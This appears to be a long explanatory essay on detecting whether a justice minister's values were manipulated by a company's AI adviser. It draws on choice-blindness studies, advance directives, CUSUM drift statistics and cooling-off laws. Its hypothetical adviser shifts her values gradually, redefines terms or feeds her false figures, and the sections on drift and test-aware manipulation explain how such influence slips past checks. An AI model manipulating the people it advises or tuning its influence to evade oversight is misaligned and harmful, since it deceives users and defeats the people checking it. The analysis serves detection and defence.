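In both experiments, the students' memory of their original belief had shifted about three quarters of the way to their new one. Students who remembered the article better were no better at remembering their former view. Some of the error must be ordinary forgetting over several weeks, and the students gave their present belief just before recalling the old one, so the objection about question order applies here too. The beliefs were also about a fact, and most of the students had no children. Still, the minister could honestly say that she had never really opposed detention, and a tester without a written record would have no reason to doubt her.

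### People who defend answers they never gave

A written record helps only if nobody has altered it, and people are bad at noticing alterations. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some participants rated general moral principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news. The participants then turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them.

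By that point a lightly glued slip of paper had come off the page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing versions of two statements that meant the opposite of the originals. The ratings had not changed, so someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

Participants corrected a reversed answer, or said afterwards that something had felt wrong, in only 47% of cases, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged the transcribed explanations, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Nearly a third of reversals went unnoticed even when the original answer was at the end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were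 no better at noticing reversals than others. Psychologists call this failure to notice reversals choice blindness.

The new opinions can last. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, in which a tablet moved two of each participant's answers on Swedish political issues to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of these reversals. They rated the same issues again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. The table gives the share of answers in these later ratings that were on the opposite side from the original, with the first experiment listed first.

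| Type of answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, and the participant accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Reversed, and the participant corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Left alone | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

The bottom row is another measure of ordinary variation. Within a week, roughly one in seven untouched answers had crossed to the other side of the scale.

Comparing the top and bottom rows somewhat exaggerates the effect, because participants were less confident of the answers whose reversal they accepted, and such answers may be more changeable anyway. Among all reversed answers, accepted or not, about 26% in the first experiment and 27% in the second were on the opposite side after a week, still well above the 12% and 17% for untouched answers. The shift was larger when participants had to explain the false answer than when they only had to confirm it,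 so they seem to have partly persuaded themselves.

Other researchers doubt that people are as blind as this suggests. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs and sometimes showed them the one they had rejected. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified others, bringing the total to 92%. Their pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention, as pupils do in surprise. Several said they had kept quiet because they thought the swap was part of the experiment.

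Participants who noticed the switch and politely said nothing probably explain some of the Lund results, but not all of them. When Hall and colleagues explained the trick and asked whether anyone had suspected anything, the participants reported only a few more reversals. And someone who had noticed the switch and kept quiet would have no reason to give a different answer a week later.

The size of the effect varies with the set-up. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that participants corrected 12% of reversals in an experiment that used a paper trick, and 41% in another whose procedure was less like a magic trick. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, found no change in how people intended to vote, unlike earlier Swedish work. Participants were also less confident of the reversed answers, even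 when they had not noticed the reversal.

The minister therefore cannot vouch for the record of her earlier values that a value-consistency check uses as its baseline. If someone changed the record, she might accept the change and supply reasons for it. Whoever controls the record could also use it to manipulate her. An adviser that "reminded" her each week of a softer position than she had held would be repeating the Lund experiment on a person with power. The company that runs the adviser should therefore never hold the only copy of the record.

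Giving the record to a separate AI does not automatically solve the problem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that 50 people who compared pairs of AI answers missed 91% of secret swaps. Wu then calmly told fifteen language models, since overtaken by newer ones, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. Some of the objections depended on the model being able to see its earlier reasoning. When Wu removed that reasoning and left only the choice, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

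### Whether the earlier self has any authority

Even if the record the minister wrote is accurate and she really has abandoned her principle, that doesn't settle whether anyone should side with her earlier self over her present one.

Derek Parfit described a case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and cannot be revoked without his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

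Parfit thought the wife could reasonably feel bound by her promise. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But she made this promise to the young man, and if the middle-aged man is, in the relevant sense, a different person, he cannot release her.

Many readers sympathise with her, perhaps because they like the young man's plan. But if a callous young landowner made his wife promise to block any future act of generosity, and he grew kinder with age, few would want her to keep her word. The two cases have the same structure, as Bob's and Diana's do. So an earlier self does not have authority just because it came first, or because it foresaw the change and tried to prevent it.

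Psychiatry offers a stronger case for deferring to the earlier self. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well states how they want to be treated in a future crisis. In a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, they ask doctors to treat them even if they refuse at the time, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder* (Gergel and colleagues, 2021) analysed written comments from 565 people in Britain with bipolar disorder, and 82% of them supported such directives. Most supporters said their main reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. They have been both well and ill, and they expect to be well again. The minister's case is different because she had never supported detention before and doesn't expect to return to her earlier view.

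Trials of advance directives show that people will write them if someone helps. Swanson and colleagues (2006), in *Facilitated Psychiatric Advance Directives*, offered a guided session to some of 469 patients with severe mental illness in North Carolina. Of those offered the session, 61% completed a directive or named someone to decide for them, compared with 3% of the rest.

The evidence on whether directives prevent compulsory treatment is mixed. Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) tested crisis plans that patients with psychosis in England agreed jointly with their clinicians. Among 569 people, 18% of those with a plan and 20% of those without one were later detained in hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In France, Tinland and colleagues (2022) had people with experience of mental illness help patients write their directives. Among 394 people, 27% of the group with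 directives had a compulsory admission within a year, against 40% of the others. Few of these documents were strict Ulysses contracts. A fall in admissions shows that a plan was useful, but it doesn't show that the earlier self was right to overrule the later one.

Dementia is a harder case because the later self will not recover and may be content. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. She painted the same picture day after day and enjoyed her peanut-butter sandwiches. Dworkin imagined that, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease. He argued that respect for her autonomy supports following the document, even though she now enjoys her life. People care about pleasure and comfort, but they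 also have what he called critical interests, their convictions about what makes their life as a whole good. In his view, Margo's earlier convictions still apply because she can no longer form or revise them.

Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who sign advance directives often know little about dementia and may badly misjudge what it will be like. She also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. The present patient has interests in comfort and pleasure, and Dresser thought others should not let the patient die for the sake of values she no longer has. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska later questioned a premise of Dworkin's argument, since many people with Alzheimer's can still sincerely value things long after they lose the ability to plan their lives.

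Even a clear wish can be hard to apply. In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. Her written directive asked for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right, but by the time of her death she was giving contradictory answers about whether she wanted to die. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may in some circumstances act on such a directive when the patient can no longer express her will. Healthy people also change their minds about end-of-life care. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people in better health.

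Dworkin gives the earlier Margo authority because the later one can no longer weigh her life as a whole. Supporters of Ulysses contracts give it to the healthy self because illness distorts judgement. The minister has no such impairment that a doctor could detect. She can explain her bill, answer objections and say what would change her mind. If someone bypassed her judgement, that would be a good reason to prefer her earlier position, but a tester would first have to show that it happened.

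### From a mismatch to its cause

Comparing an official's present values with their earlier commitments cannot prove that manipulation caused a change. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 officials who changed position were victims of manipulation. If all 1,000 officials' values had changed along with their positions, a perfect value-consistency check would flag every one of them. Its positive predictive value for manipulation would be 2%, the same as the base rate. A better questionnaire can rule out people who only seem to have changed, but it can't distinguish honest converts from victims.

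The check can also miss manipulation. A company could leave the minister's values alone and feed her false figures about attacks, or change her values in steps too small to cross the threshold. It could also manipulate her into keeping the same values. If she began to have honest doubts about a policy that suited the company, and the adviser talked her out of them, her answers would still match her baseline.

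Dated records can at least show when a change began. If the minister answered the same questions every six months and her answers had begun to shift before she first used the adviser, the company probably did not start the change, although it may have pushed her further. If her answers began to shift a month after she started using it, the tester can start by reading the conversations from that month.

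## Slow drift and manipulation planned around the test

The justice minister's views on detention changed over seven months, and they may have shifted only slightly on any one evening. Drift is change in steps too small to notice individually. A tester with a series of dated answers can look for drift by adding up the small deviations instead of judging each one separately.

### Adding up small deviations

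Quality engineers face the same problem in factories. A machine may begin to overfill bottles by an amount well within its normal wobble, so that no single bottle looks wrong. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of the deviations, now known as a cumulative sum or CUSUM. To apply the method to values, a tester would ask the minister the same questions every month and calculate

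S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

The tester raises an alarm when S_t reaches h. The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the number of the month, and S_t is the running total in that month. The total starts at zero.
- x_t is the distance between that month's answer and the baseline, in the direction that worries the tester. Its unit is the standard deviation of the minister's ordinary variation, which the tester has measured beforehand.
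- k is an allowance that the tester subtracts every month, so that ordinary ups and downs do not pile up.
- h is the threshold for an alarm.

Taking the larger of zero and the new total keeps the total from going negative. Otherwise, a minister who had spent two years slightly more liberal than her baseline would build up a negative total that could hide a later change in the other direction. The tester keeps two totals, one for each direction of change, as the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* does for factory measurements.

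According to Bourazas's university lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best k is half the size of the shift the tester most wants to catch. A common default is 0.5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation. A small k is good at finding small shifts but slow to react to large ones.

A lower h detects shifts sooner but raises more false alarms. Engineers measure both effects with the average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before a signal. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. With monthly checks, k at 0.5 and h at 5, a standard approximation gives an average of about 78 years before a false alarm and about 10 months to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Lowering h to 4 detects the shift about two months sooner but cuts the average time before a false alarm to 28 years.

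With h at 4, a tester who watches one minister would get a false alarm about once every 28 years, but a tester who watches 1,000 officials would get about 36 a year. Raising h to 5 would reduce that to about 13 a year. These figures assume that the noise in one month is unrelated to the noise in the next. A political crisis that affects someone's answers for half a year would make false alarms more common.

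The table shows the running total in three cases, with k at 0.5, h at 5 and no noise. In the first, the minister's answers suddenly shift by 2 standard deviations and stay there. In the other two, they drift by 0.1 standard deviations a month.

| Month | Sudden shift of 2 | Drift, measured from a fixed baseline | Drift, measured from the previous month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.0 (alarm) | 0 | 0 |
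| 10 | | 1.5 | 0 |
| 14 | | 4.5 | 0 |
| 15 | | 5.5 (alarm) | 0 |
| 60 | | | 0 |

The sudden shift adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 each month, so the total passes 5 in month 4. The drift adds nothing for the first five months, because the allowance cancels it. It then adds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, which triggers the alarm in month 15, when the minister has moved by 1.5 in all. A cruder rule that flagged the latest answer only if it was 3 standard deviations from the baseline would not catch the drift until month 30, and would never catch the sudden shift of 2.

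If the tester compares each month only with the one before, x_t is always 0.1 and the total stays at zero. After five years the minister has moved 6 standard deviations without triggering an alarm.

### Fixed and updated baselines

A patient enough manipulator can therefore shift someone's values any distance without being detected if the tester's baseline moves with them. Few testers would renew the baseline every month, but a yearly renewal can fail too. If the tester takes a new baseline each January and resets the running total to zero, the same drift brings the total to only 2.8 by December, so the alarm never goes off. If the tester renews the baseline but carries the total over, the alarm goes off in month 34 instead of month 15.

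There is still good reason to renew a baseline, because a test against a fixed one eventually flags ordinary growth. If the minister's values drifted honestly by 0.02 standard deviations a month, a fifth of the speed in the example, the alarm would go off in month 47, when she had moved by less than one standard deviation. A sudden but honest change of mind that moved her by one standard deviation would set it off in month 10. The alarm would then keep sounding for the rest of her career, since she has no intention of moving back. In the Dutch surveys by Leijen and colleagues, many people's values had changed considerably over 12 years, so a tester who never renewed a baseline would end up flagging a large share of long-serving officials.

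One compromise is to keep the original baseline and regularly update a second one. The updated baseline catches sudden changes in a person whose values have also changed legitimately over time, while the original shows how far those values have moved in total. Someone must still decide whether an alarm against the original warrants an inquiry or only reflects ordinary change over, say, twenty years in politics. If the inquiry wrongly clears a manipulated change, the manipulated values become part of the new baseline, and the test will then flag departures from them.

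### How well people notice gradual change

The minister's colleagues have no record of how much she has changed in total. If they compare her with how she was last week, their baseline already includes the earlier changes. The best-known experiments on whether people judge others' conduct against a shifting baseline like this now look unreliable.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had 76 people play the part of auditors. Each saw photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and someone's estimate of the amount, and could approve the estimate by signing a statement that it was within 10% of the truth. Signing paid 4% of the estimate. Each approval had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. One group saw estimates that were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. The other saw estimates that climbed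 to $14 by about 40 cents a round. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

In a second experiment, with 74 people, approval rates were 43% in the gradual group and 12% in the abrupt group. When these participants then guessed the amounts themselves, the gradual group's average was $11.14 and the abrupt group's was $10.23. The gradual increase seems to have changed what people saw as well as what they were willing to approve, although neither group's average reached $14.

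In February 2025, however, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a page about the paper's data, that he no longer stands by the paper. He had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, and it did not confirm the original result. The page also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data. The research blog Data Colada had earlier reported evidence of fraud in four other papers by Gino, in *Clusterfake*. Harvard dismissed her in May 2025, according to a review of Bazerman's book *Inside An Academic Scandal*. Gino denies falsifying data. Whether or not the 2009 paper's data were falsified, its percentages are no longer good evidence that observers overlook gradual change.

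*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people's own small transgressions lead to larger ones. In one experiment, described by the Association for Psychological Science in *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. For each correct answer, one group could take 25 cents in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. A second group could take nothing until the third round, then $2.50, and a control group could take $2.50 throughout. Hidden codes on the worksheets let the researchers see who had cheated. Big Think quotes the researchers as saying that 60% of the first group cheated in the final round, compared with about 30% of the second. With about 24 students in each group, that is a difference of roughly seven people.

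Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed a different experiment by Welsh's team, in which 92 people judged which side of a screen held more dots and could earn more by lying. By the end, 26.1% (about 12 people) of those whose opportunities to cheat had grown gradually were cheating at every chance, compared with 6.5% (about 3 people) of those whose opportunities came suddenly. The reanalysis isn't a replication because it uses the same data.

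Several studies suggest the opposite. *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes four by Köbis and colleagues. In the first, 86 students ran imaginary construction companies that bid for public contracts. Some could bribe the official at once with a private holiday. Others had to start with a banquet and could offer the holiday later, at the same total cost. Students were much more likely to offer the large bribe when they could do it in one step, and the other three studies had similar results.

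How participants are paid may explain part of the conflict. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, had 76 students report 20 dice rolls that they could lie about for money. Lying rose over the rounds when one randomly chosen round determined their pay, but rose and then fell when they were paid for every round. So people do not always lie more as opportunities repeat, and a manipulator who moves slowly is not guaranteed to do better than one who makes a single good offer.

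In one of Reeck and Ariely's own experiments, 79 people did a version of the dots task. Among those who saw a running total of their earnings, 45.0% ended up cheating continuously, compared with 10.3% of those who saw a running count of how often they had answered "left" and "right". The continuous cheaters judged such cheating about as harshly as everyone else did, and they rated their own conduct as less ethical than others rated theirs. Their conduct had changed but the standard they professed had not, so they would probably have passed a questionnaire about honesty. The study is small, and Ariely co-wrote, with Gino and Bazerman, a 2012 paper that its journal retracted in 2021 over fraudulent data. Ariely denies falsifying any data. The experiment is worth repeating independently, because showing officials a plain record of their own decisions takes little effort.

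Observers may also see a decline where there isn't one. In *On the Highway to Hell*, Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro ran four studies testing whether people expect someone who behaves immorally to keep getting worse. In the first, participants judged that a person who had committed one immoral act was more likely to behave immorally in the future than to have done so in the past. A colleague who disapproves of the minister's first small concession on detention may therefore see every later one as part of a decline.

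### When the manipulator knows the test

So far the manipulator has worked slowly but ignored the test. Test-aware manipulation is planned with knowledge of the test meant to detect it. The tester can't observe the minister's values directly and infers them from her answers. That inference may be sound as long as nobody is trying to change how her answers relate to her values. A company that knows the questions has a reason to prefer influence that gets it the bill it wants without changing her answers.

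Manipulation can come to evade the check without anyone at the company planning it in detail. Suppose the company withdraws every version of its adviser whose users fail the check. The remaining versions will tend to be those whose influence the check cannot detect, even if no engineer knows how that influence works.

Suppose manipulators learn the test in the earlier example of 1,000 officials, and its sensitivity drops from 90% to 30%. It then flags 6 of the 20 victims instead of 18, but still flags 98 officials who were not manipulated, so its positive predictive value falls from 16% to about 6%. The other 14 victims pass, and could truthfully tell parliament so. A pass becomes almost useless as evidence that an official was not manipulated, because about 1.6% of those who pass are victims, up from about 0.2% before and hardly less than the 2% among everyone tested.

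Answers can stay fixed while the words change meaning. The minister may go on agreeing strongly that the state must never detain people without charge, while coming to think of the people in the company's centres as residents under protective supervision. Meanings also change without any manipulation. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, responded to a team that had repeated Shafir's experiments on choice with the original wording and failed to reproduce some of the results. They found that over three decades, several attributes in the questions had gone from attractive to unattractive, or the reverse. Versions with updated attributes reproduced the original findings. Shafir was defending his own work, but in any questionnaire that runs for decades, the same wording may come to mean something different to the people answering it.

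The other weak point is the facts people apply their values to. If the company gives the minister false figures about attacks, she would rightly pass even a perfect test of her values, but the company would still get its law.

### Defences and their costs

Concrete cases are harder to redefine than principles. The tester can describe a man whom the police hold in a locked building for 30 days without telling him what he is supposed to have done, and ask whether the minister would allow it, instead of asking her about "detention". The description can also state facts such as the number of attacks in the past year, so that a change in her estimate of the danger doesn't affect her answer. The tester can separately ask how many attacks she believes there were and check her reply against official records. Using cases makes the test somewhat less precise, because people's judgements about divisive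 cases vary from day to day. Cases also go out of date as laws and technology change. A minister's beliefs about threats may rest on secret intelligence that the tester isn't allowed to see.

Varying the questions and keeping them secret makes them harder to prepare for. But two questions about liberty are never equally demanding, so some apparent changes will come from switching questions. If switching makes the noise 50% larger, each real change adds only two thirds as much to the running total. In the worked example, this would delay the alarm for the sudden shift from month 4 to month 6, and the alarm for the drift from month 15 to month 20. The tester can reduce this noise by trying the questions on other people first, though any of them might pass the questions on.

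Secrecy also creates a political problem, because an official who can't see the questions can't easily argue that they were unfair, and whoever writes them gains a power over people's careers that is easy to overlook. Publishing retired questions would let outsiders judge their quality without revealing the current ones.

A tester can also compare the minister's choices with her statements. If she still says that liberty comes first but signs longer and longer detention orders, her conduct has drifted like that of the cheaters Reeck and Ariely observed. Software that labels changes of stance in speeches could automate part of this comparison. However, ministers vote with their party, trade one bill for another and respond to facts, so the test will often flag honest politicians. It will also miss a minister who has been fully converted, because her statements will match her choices.

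Combining several measures helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three measures flags 60% of manipulated officials and 5% of honest ones, independently of the others. For the same 1,000 officials, the expected results are as follows.

| Rule | Manipulated officials flagged (of 20) | Honest officials flagged (of 980) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 12 | 49 | 20% |
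| Any one of three | 19 | 140 | 12% |
| At least two of three | 13 | 7 | 65% |

Requiring two of the three measures to raise an alarm catches slightly more victims than using a single measure and cuts false alarms to a seventh. As with the outward signs of a change, this improvement depends on the measures being independent. Three questionnaires that the minister fills in on the same evening would be little better than one, because one manipulation could defeat all three and one honest change of heart could trigger them.

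To be more independent, the evidence has to come from different places, such as her private answers, her signed decisions and the recollections of colleagues who never used the adviser. Each new source gives the manipulator something else to keep consistent. Each source also adds to the surveillance of an elected politician and to a file that could be used against her if it leaked.

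## Cooling-off laws and mandatory waiting periods

A cooling-off period can help check the justice minister's values without the years of records that repeated questionnaires require. If she still wanted her detention bill after a month away from her adviser, parliament might reasonably feel surer that she meant it.

Some laws make people wait before they can act. In several American states, someone who buys a handgun can't collect it for a few days. Other laws let people act immediately but give them a right to cancel afterwards. A waiting period suits acts that can't be undone. A right to cancel is easier on people who are sure of what they want, but it protects only those who know about it, change their minds in time and then use it.

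Both designs assume that whatever pushed the person will weaken before the period ends, and that the person's considered wishes will outlast it. Anger after a quarrel often fits this pattern, as does pressure from a salesman in the living room, who eventually leaves. But if an adviser talks to a minister every evening, a month's delay might only give the adviser more time to persuade her.

### Three days to change your mind

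The American three-day rule grew out of complaints about door-to-door selling. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces the idea to a 1964 British law on hire purchase (buying by instalments). Michigan passed a similar law in 1965, and other states soon followed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, held hearings in 1971 and published a national rule in October 1972. Since 1974, the rule has given people three days to cancel most door-to-door purchases.

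Witnesses at the hearings pointed out that customers can walk out of a shop but not out of their own home, and that many people find it hard to tell a visitor to leave. One witness described a magazine salesman who answered each refusal by starting his pitch over. The witness signed because it was the only way to get the salesman to leave. When he read the contract afterwards, it differed from what the salesman had described. He tried to cancel immediately, but the company refused. A three-day right to cancel would have served him well, because the salesman had never changed what the witness wanted.

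In 2010, Sovern's research assistants called 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, to ask how often buyers use cooling-off rights. Two hundred agreed to answer questions, and 155 of them gave customers a written notice of their right to cancel. Of those 155, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, 29% said that fewer than 1% did, and 3% said that at least 10% did.

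Customers seemed more likely to cancel when sellers told them aloud that they could. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told customers aloud. One seller admitted to avoiding the subject because mentioning it might prompt a cancellation. The comparison wasn't an experiment, and sellers who explain the right may differ in other ways, such as having more hesitant customers whom they want to reassure. The figures are also the sellers' own estimates.

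Sovern considers two explanations for the low number of cancellations. The law may be failing because buyers don't know their rights or become attached to what they have agreed to buy. People value things more once they think of them as their own, and tend to dismiss evidence that they chose badly. Or the law may have led sellers to give up the high-pressure tactics that would have caused cancellations, so hardly anyone needs it. Sovern finds the second explanation implausible because dishonest sellers have little to fear from cancellations that rarely happen. His argument isn't decisive, since cancellations could be rare because the threat of them deters sellers. But that threat is weak if many buyers have never heard of the right to cancel. Sovern also concedes that the worst sellers may have refused to take part in his survey.

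The critic Fred McChesney suggested in 1984 that the problem might never have been widespread. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something covered by the rule in the previous year. None had used the rule to cancel, and 78% of the buyers said they were very satisfied. But 82% had received their goods only after the three days were over. Within that time, they could reconsider whether they wanted an encyclopedia, but couldn't check its quality. The minister would face the same difficulty during a month's delay, since the consequences of detaining people would appear only after her bill became law.

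Hoeppner (2012), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, argues that a right to cancel gives sellers a reason to look for persuasion that outlasts the cancellation period. He also expects too few people to cancel, because doing nothing leaves the contract in place. He would instead have the sale lapse unless the buyer confirms it. In 1970, the US National Consumer Law Center drafted a model law with a similar rule, under which people who bought away from a shop owed nothing until they confirmed the purchase in writing.

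Requiring buyers to confirm a sale, instead of giving them a right to cancel it, can stop purchases that people want. Suppose 20 of 100 buyers regret their purchase, 80 still want it, and half of each group never return a form. Under a right to cancel, 10 people are stuck with something they don't want. If the sale requires confirmation, nobody is, but 40 people lose something they did want, at least until they order it again. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an unwanted contract is compared with the loss of a wanted one.

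Legislatures already use confirmation for some important decisions. Sweden's parliament normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, requires similar confirmation after the law has taken effect. If parliament passed the minister's bill with such a clause, she or her successor would have to make the case for detention again, and by then the adviser's role might have come to light.

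### Waiting for a handgun

Researchers studying handgun waiting periods can measure deaths as well as whether buyers change their minds. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses every change in American state laws on handgun waits between 1970 and 2014 to compare changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with changes in other states over the same years. The waits were typically two to seven days. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that deaths in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers adjusted for background checks, poverty, income, alcohol consumption and several other factors, but acknowledge that they couldn't account for everything that varies between states, such as policing tactics.

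States might also adopt waits for reasons related to their level of violence. The federal Brady Act offered a way around this problem. From February 1994, it required people buying handguns from licensed dealers to wait five days for a background check. Some states already had a wait, and others had an instant check that made one unnecessary, so the act created new waits in only 19 states. These lasted until November 1998, when a national instant check replaced them. Luca and colleagues analysed the years around this change separately, as a natural experiment.

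In *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) also compared states before and after changes in their laws, but they reached a different conclusion about homicide. The table compares the estimates.

| Analysis | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, 1970–2014 | 17% lower | 7–11% lower |
| Luca and colleagues, 1990–1998 | 17% lower | 6% lower |
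| Edwards and colleagues | No significant change | 2–5% lower |

The 17% reduction in the longer analysis amounts to about 36 fewer gun homicides a year in an average state. Killings by other means did not rise significantly, so killers don't seem to have switched weapons. The suicide estimate is less reliable, because it did not hold up when Luca and colleagues allowed each state its own long-term trend. In some of their models, people also seem to have partly switched to other methods. Edwards and colleagues, however, found no significant rise in suicides by other means.

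An earlier study of the Brady Act, by Ludwig and Cook (2000), found no significant effect on homicide, and a fall in gun suicides only among people aged 55 and over. Luca and colleagues reply that Ludwig and Cook misclassified states that already had waits or that chose instant checks. The two teams classify 16 of the roughly 50 states differently. In its 2020 review of gun policy studies, the research organisation RAND did not give the evidence on waiting periods its highest grade.

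Koenig and Schindler (2023), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, studied the surge in demand for guns across the United States in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states that delayed purchases, and homicide rates there were a few per cent lower during the surge than in states where buyers could take a gun home at once. A buyer with a settled wish for a gun should be willing to wait a few days, so the smaller rise in sales suggests that some purchases were impulsive.

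There is fairly good evidence that short waits for guns prevent some deaths, though the size of the effect is uncertain and studies differ on whether it comes from fewer murders, fewer suicides or both. But a wait can prevent a death without anyone learning which buyer was dangerous. It can work even if the buyer never reconsiders, as long as the quarrel is over by the time they collect the gun. Similarly, delaying the minister's bill might prevent harm without helping anyone find out whether the company manipulated her.

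### A day's wait before buying crypto

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires people to wait at least 24 hours before first buying crypto from a firm. When the regulator announced the rule in 2023, its executive director Sheldon Mills said that many people regret deciding in haste, according to Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors*.

The waiting period starts when a new customer asks to see an offer they could act on, and the firm can't show them the offer until the period ends. The firm must then let the customer choose whether to continue or leave, and give both options equal prominence. The rule therefore combines a wait with confirmation, much as Hoeppner recommends for doorstep sales, and a customer who loses interest can drop out by doing nothing.

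Firms have not always applied the waiting period well. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) reviewed a sample of firms and found that all of them had introduced the wait, but several didn't offer a clear choice to leave or made leaving less prominent than continuing. Some let customers deposit money during the wait without first explaining the withdrawal fee. Customers who had deposited money would then have a reason to continue that was unrelated to whether crypto was a good investment.

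There seems to be no public figure for how many people drop out during the FCA's 24-hour wait. Even with one, it would be hard to tell what the wait achieves, because some people will have thought better of buying, while others will have forgotten, grown annoyed or bought from a foreign firm that ignores the rule. It would be more useful to compare the later losses and regrets of similar customers who did and didn't have to wait. The FCA let firms postpone the rule from October 2023 to January 2024, which might have allowed a rough comparison, since some customers may have had to wait during that period while others did not. However, firms that chose to postpone may have attracted different customers.

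The crypto industry wants the waiting period removed. Global Digital Finance and Crypto Council for Innovation's *FCA Discussion Paper DP25/3 on Expanding Consumer Access to Investments* (2026), a submission from two associations of crypto firms, argues that the wait and similar requirements hinder investment "without a clear link to consumer outcomes". The associations would prefer more financial education. Their members would benefit from quicker sign-ups, but the complaint is hard to answer without data on outcomes.

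The FCA views delay more favourably. In *Expanding Consumer Access to Investments* (2025), it described its promotion rules, which include the 24-hour wait, as "positive frictions" that encourage more considered decisions, and asked for views on whether the rules achieve their aim. In its October 2026 feedback statement, *FS26/3*, it said it would review its promotion rules for high-risk investments and check whether they treat products with similar risks consistently.

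### Waiting periods for abortion

Many American states make a woman wait between an information session and an abortion. Supporters say the decision is serious and irreversible, and that some women will change their minds given time. Opponents say most women have thought it through by the time they reach a clinic, and that the wait mainly makes an abortion harder to get.

In *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, Roberts, Turok and colleagues (2016) studied the state's unusually long wait. They surveyed 500 women at their information visit and reached 309 of them three weeks later. By then, 86% of the 309 had had an abortion and 8% were no longer seeking one. Most of the others had miscarried, had turned out not to be pregnant or were still seeking an abortion.

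The 8% doesn't measure the effect of the wait, because every woman in the study had to wait and there was no comparison group. Some who were undecided at the first visit would presumably have continued the pregnancy anyway. The researchers also lost touch with nearly two in five of the women, who may have changed their minds more or less often than those who answered.

The delay burdened women who didn't change their minds. Although the law required three days, an average of eight passed between the information visit and the abortion, because women had to arrange a second appointment around work, travel and the clinic's schedule. Many had extra expenses, and the wait pushed at least one woman past her clinic's time limit for abortions. In Tennessee, which introduced a 48-hour wait and a second visit in 2015, Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021) estimated that the share of abortions performed in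 the second trimester rose by more than half. Later abortions cost more and carry a higher risk of complications, though the risk remains low.

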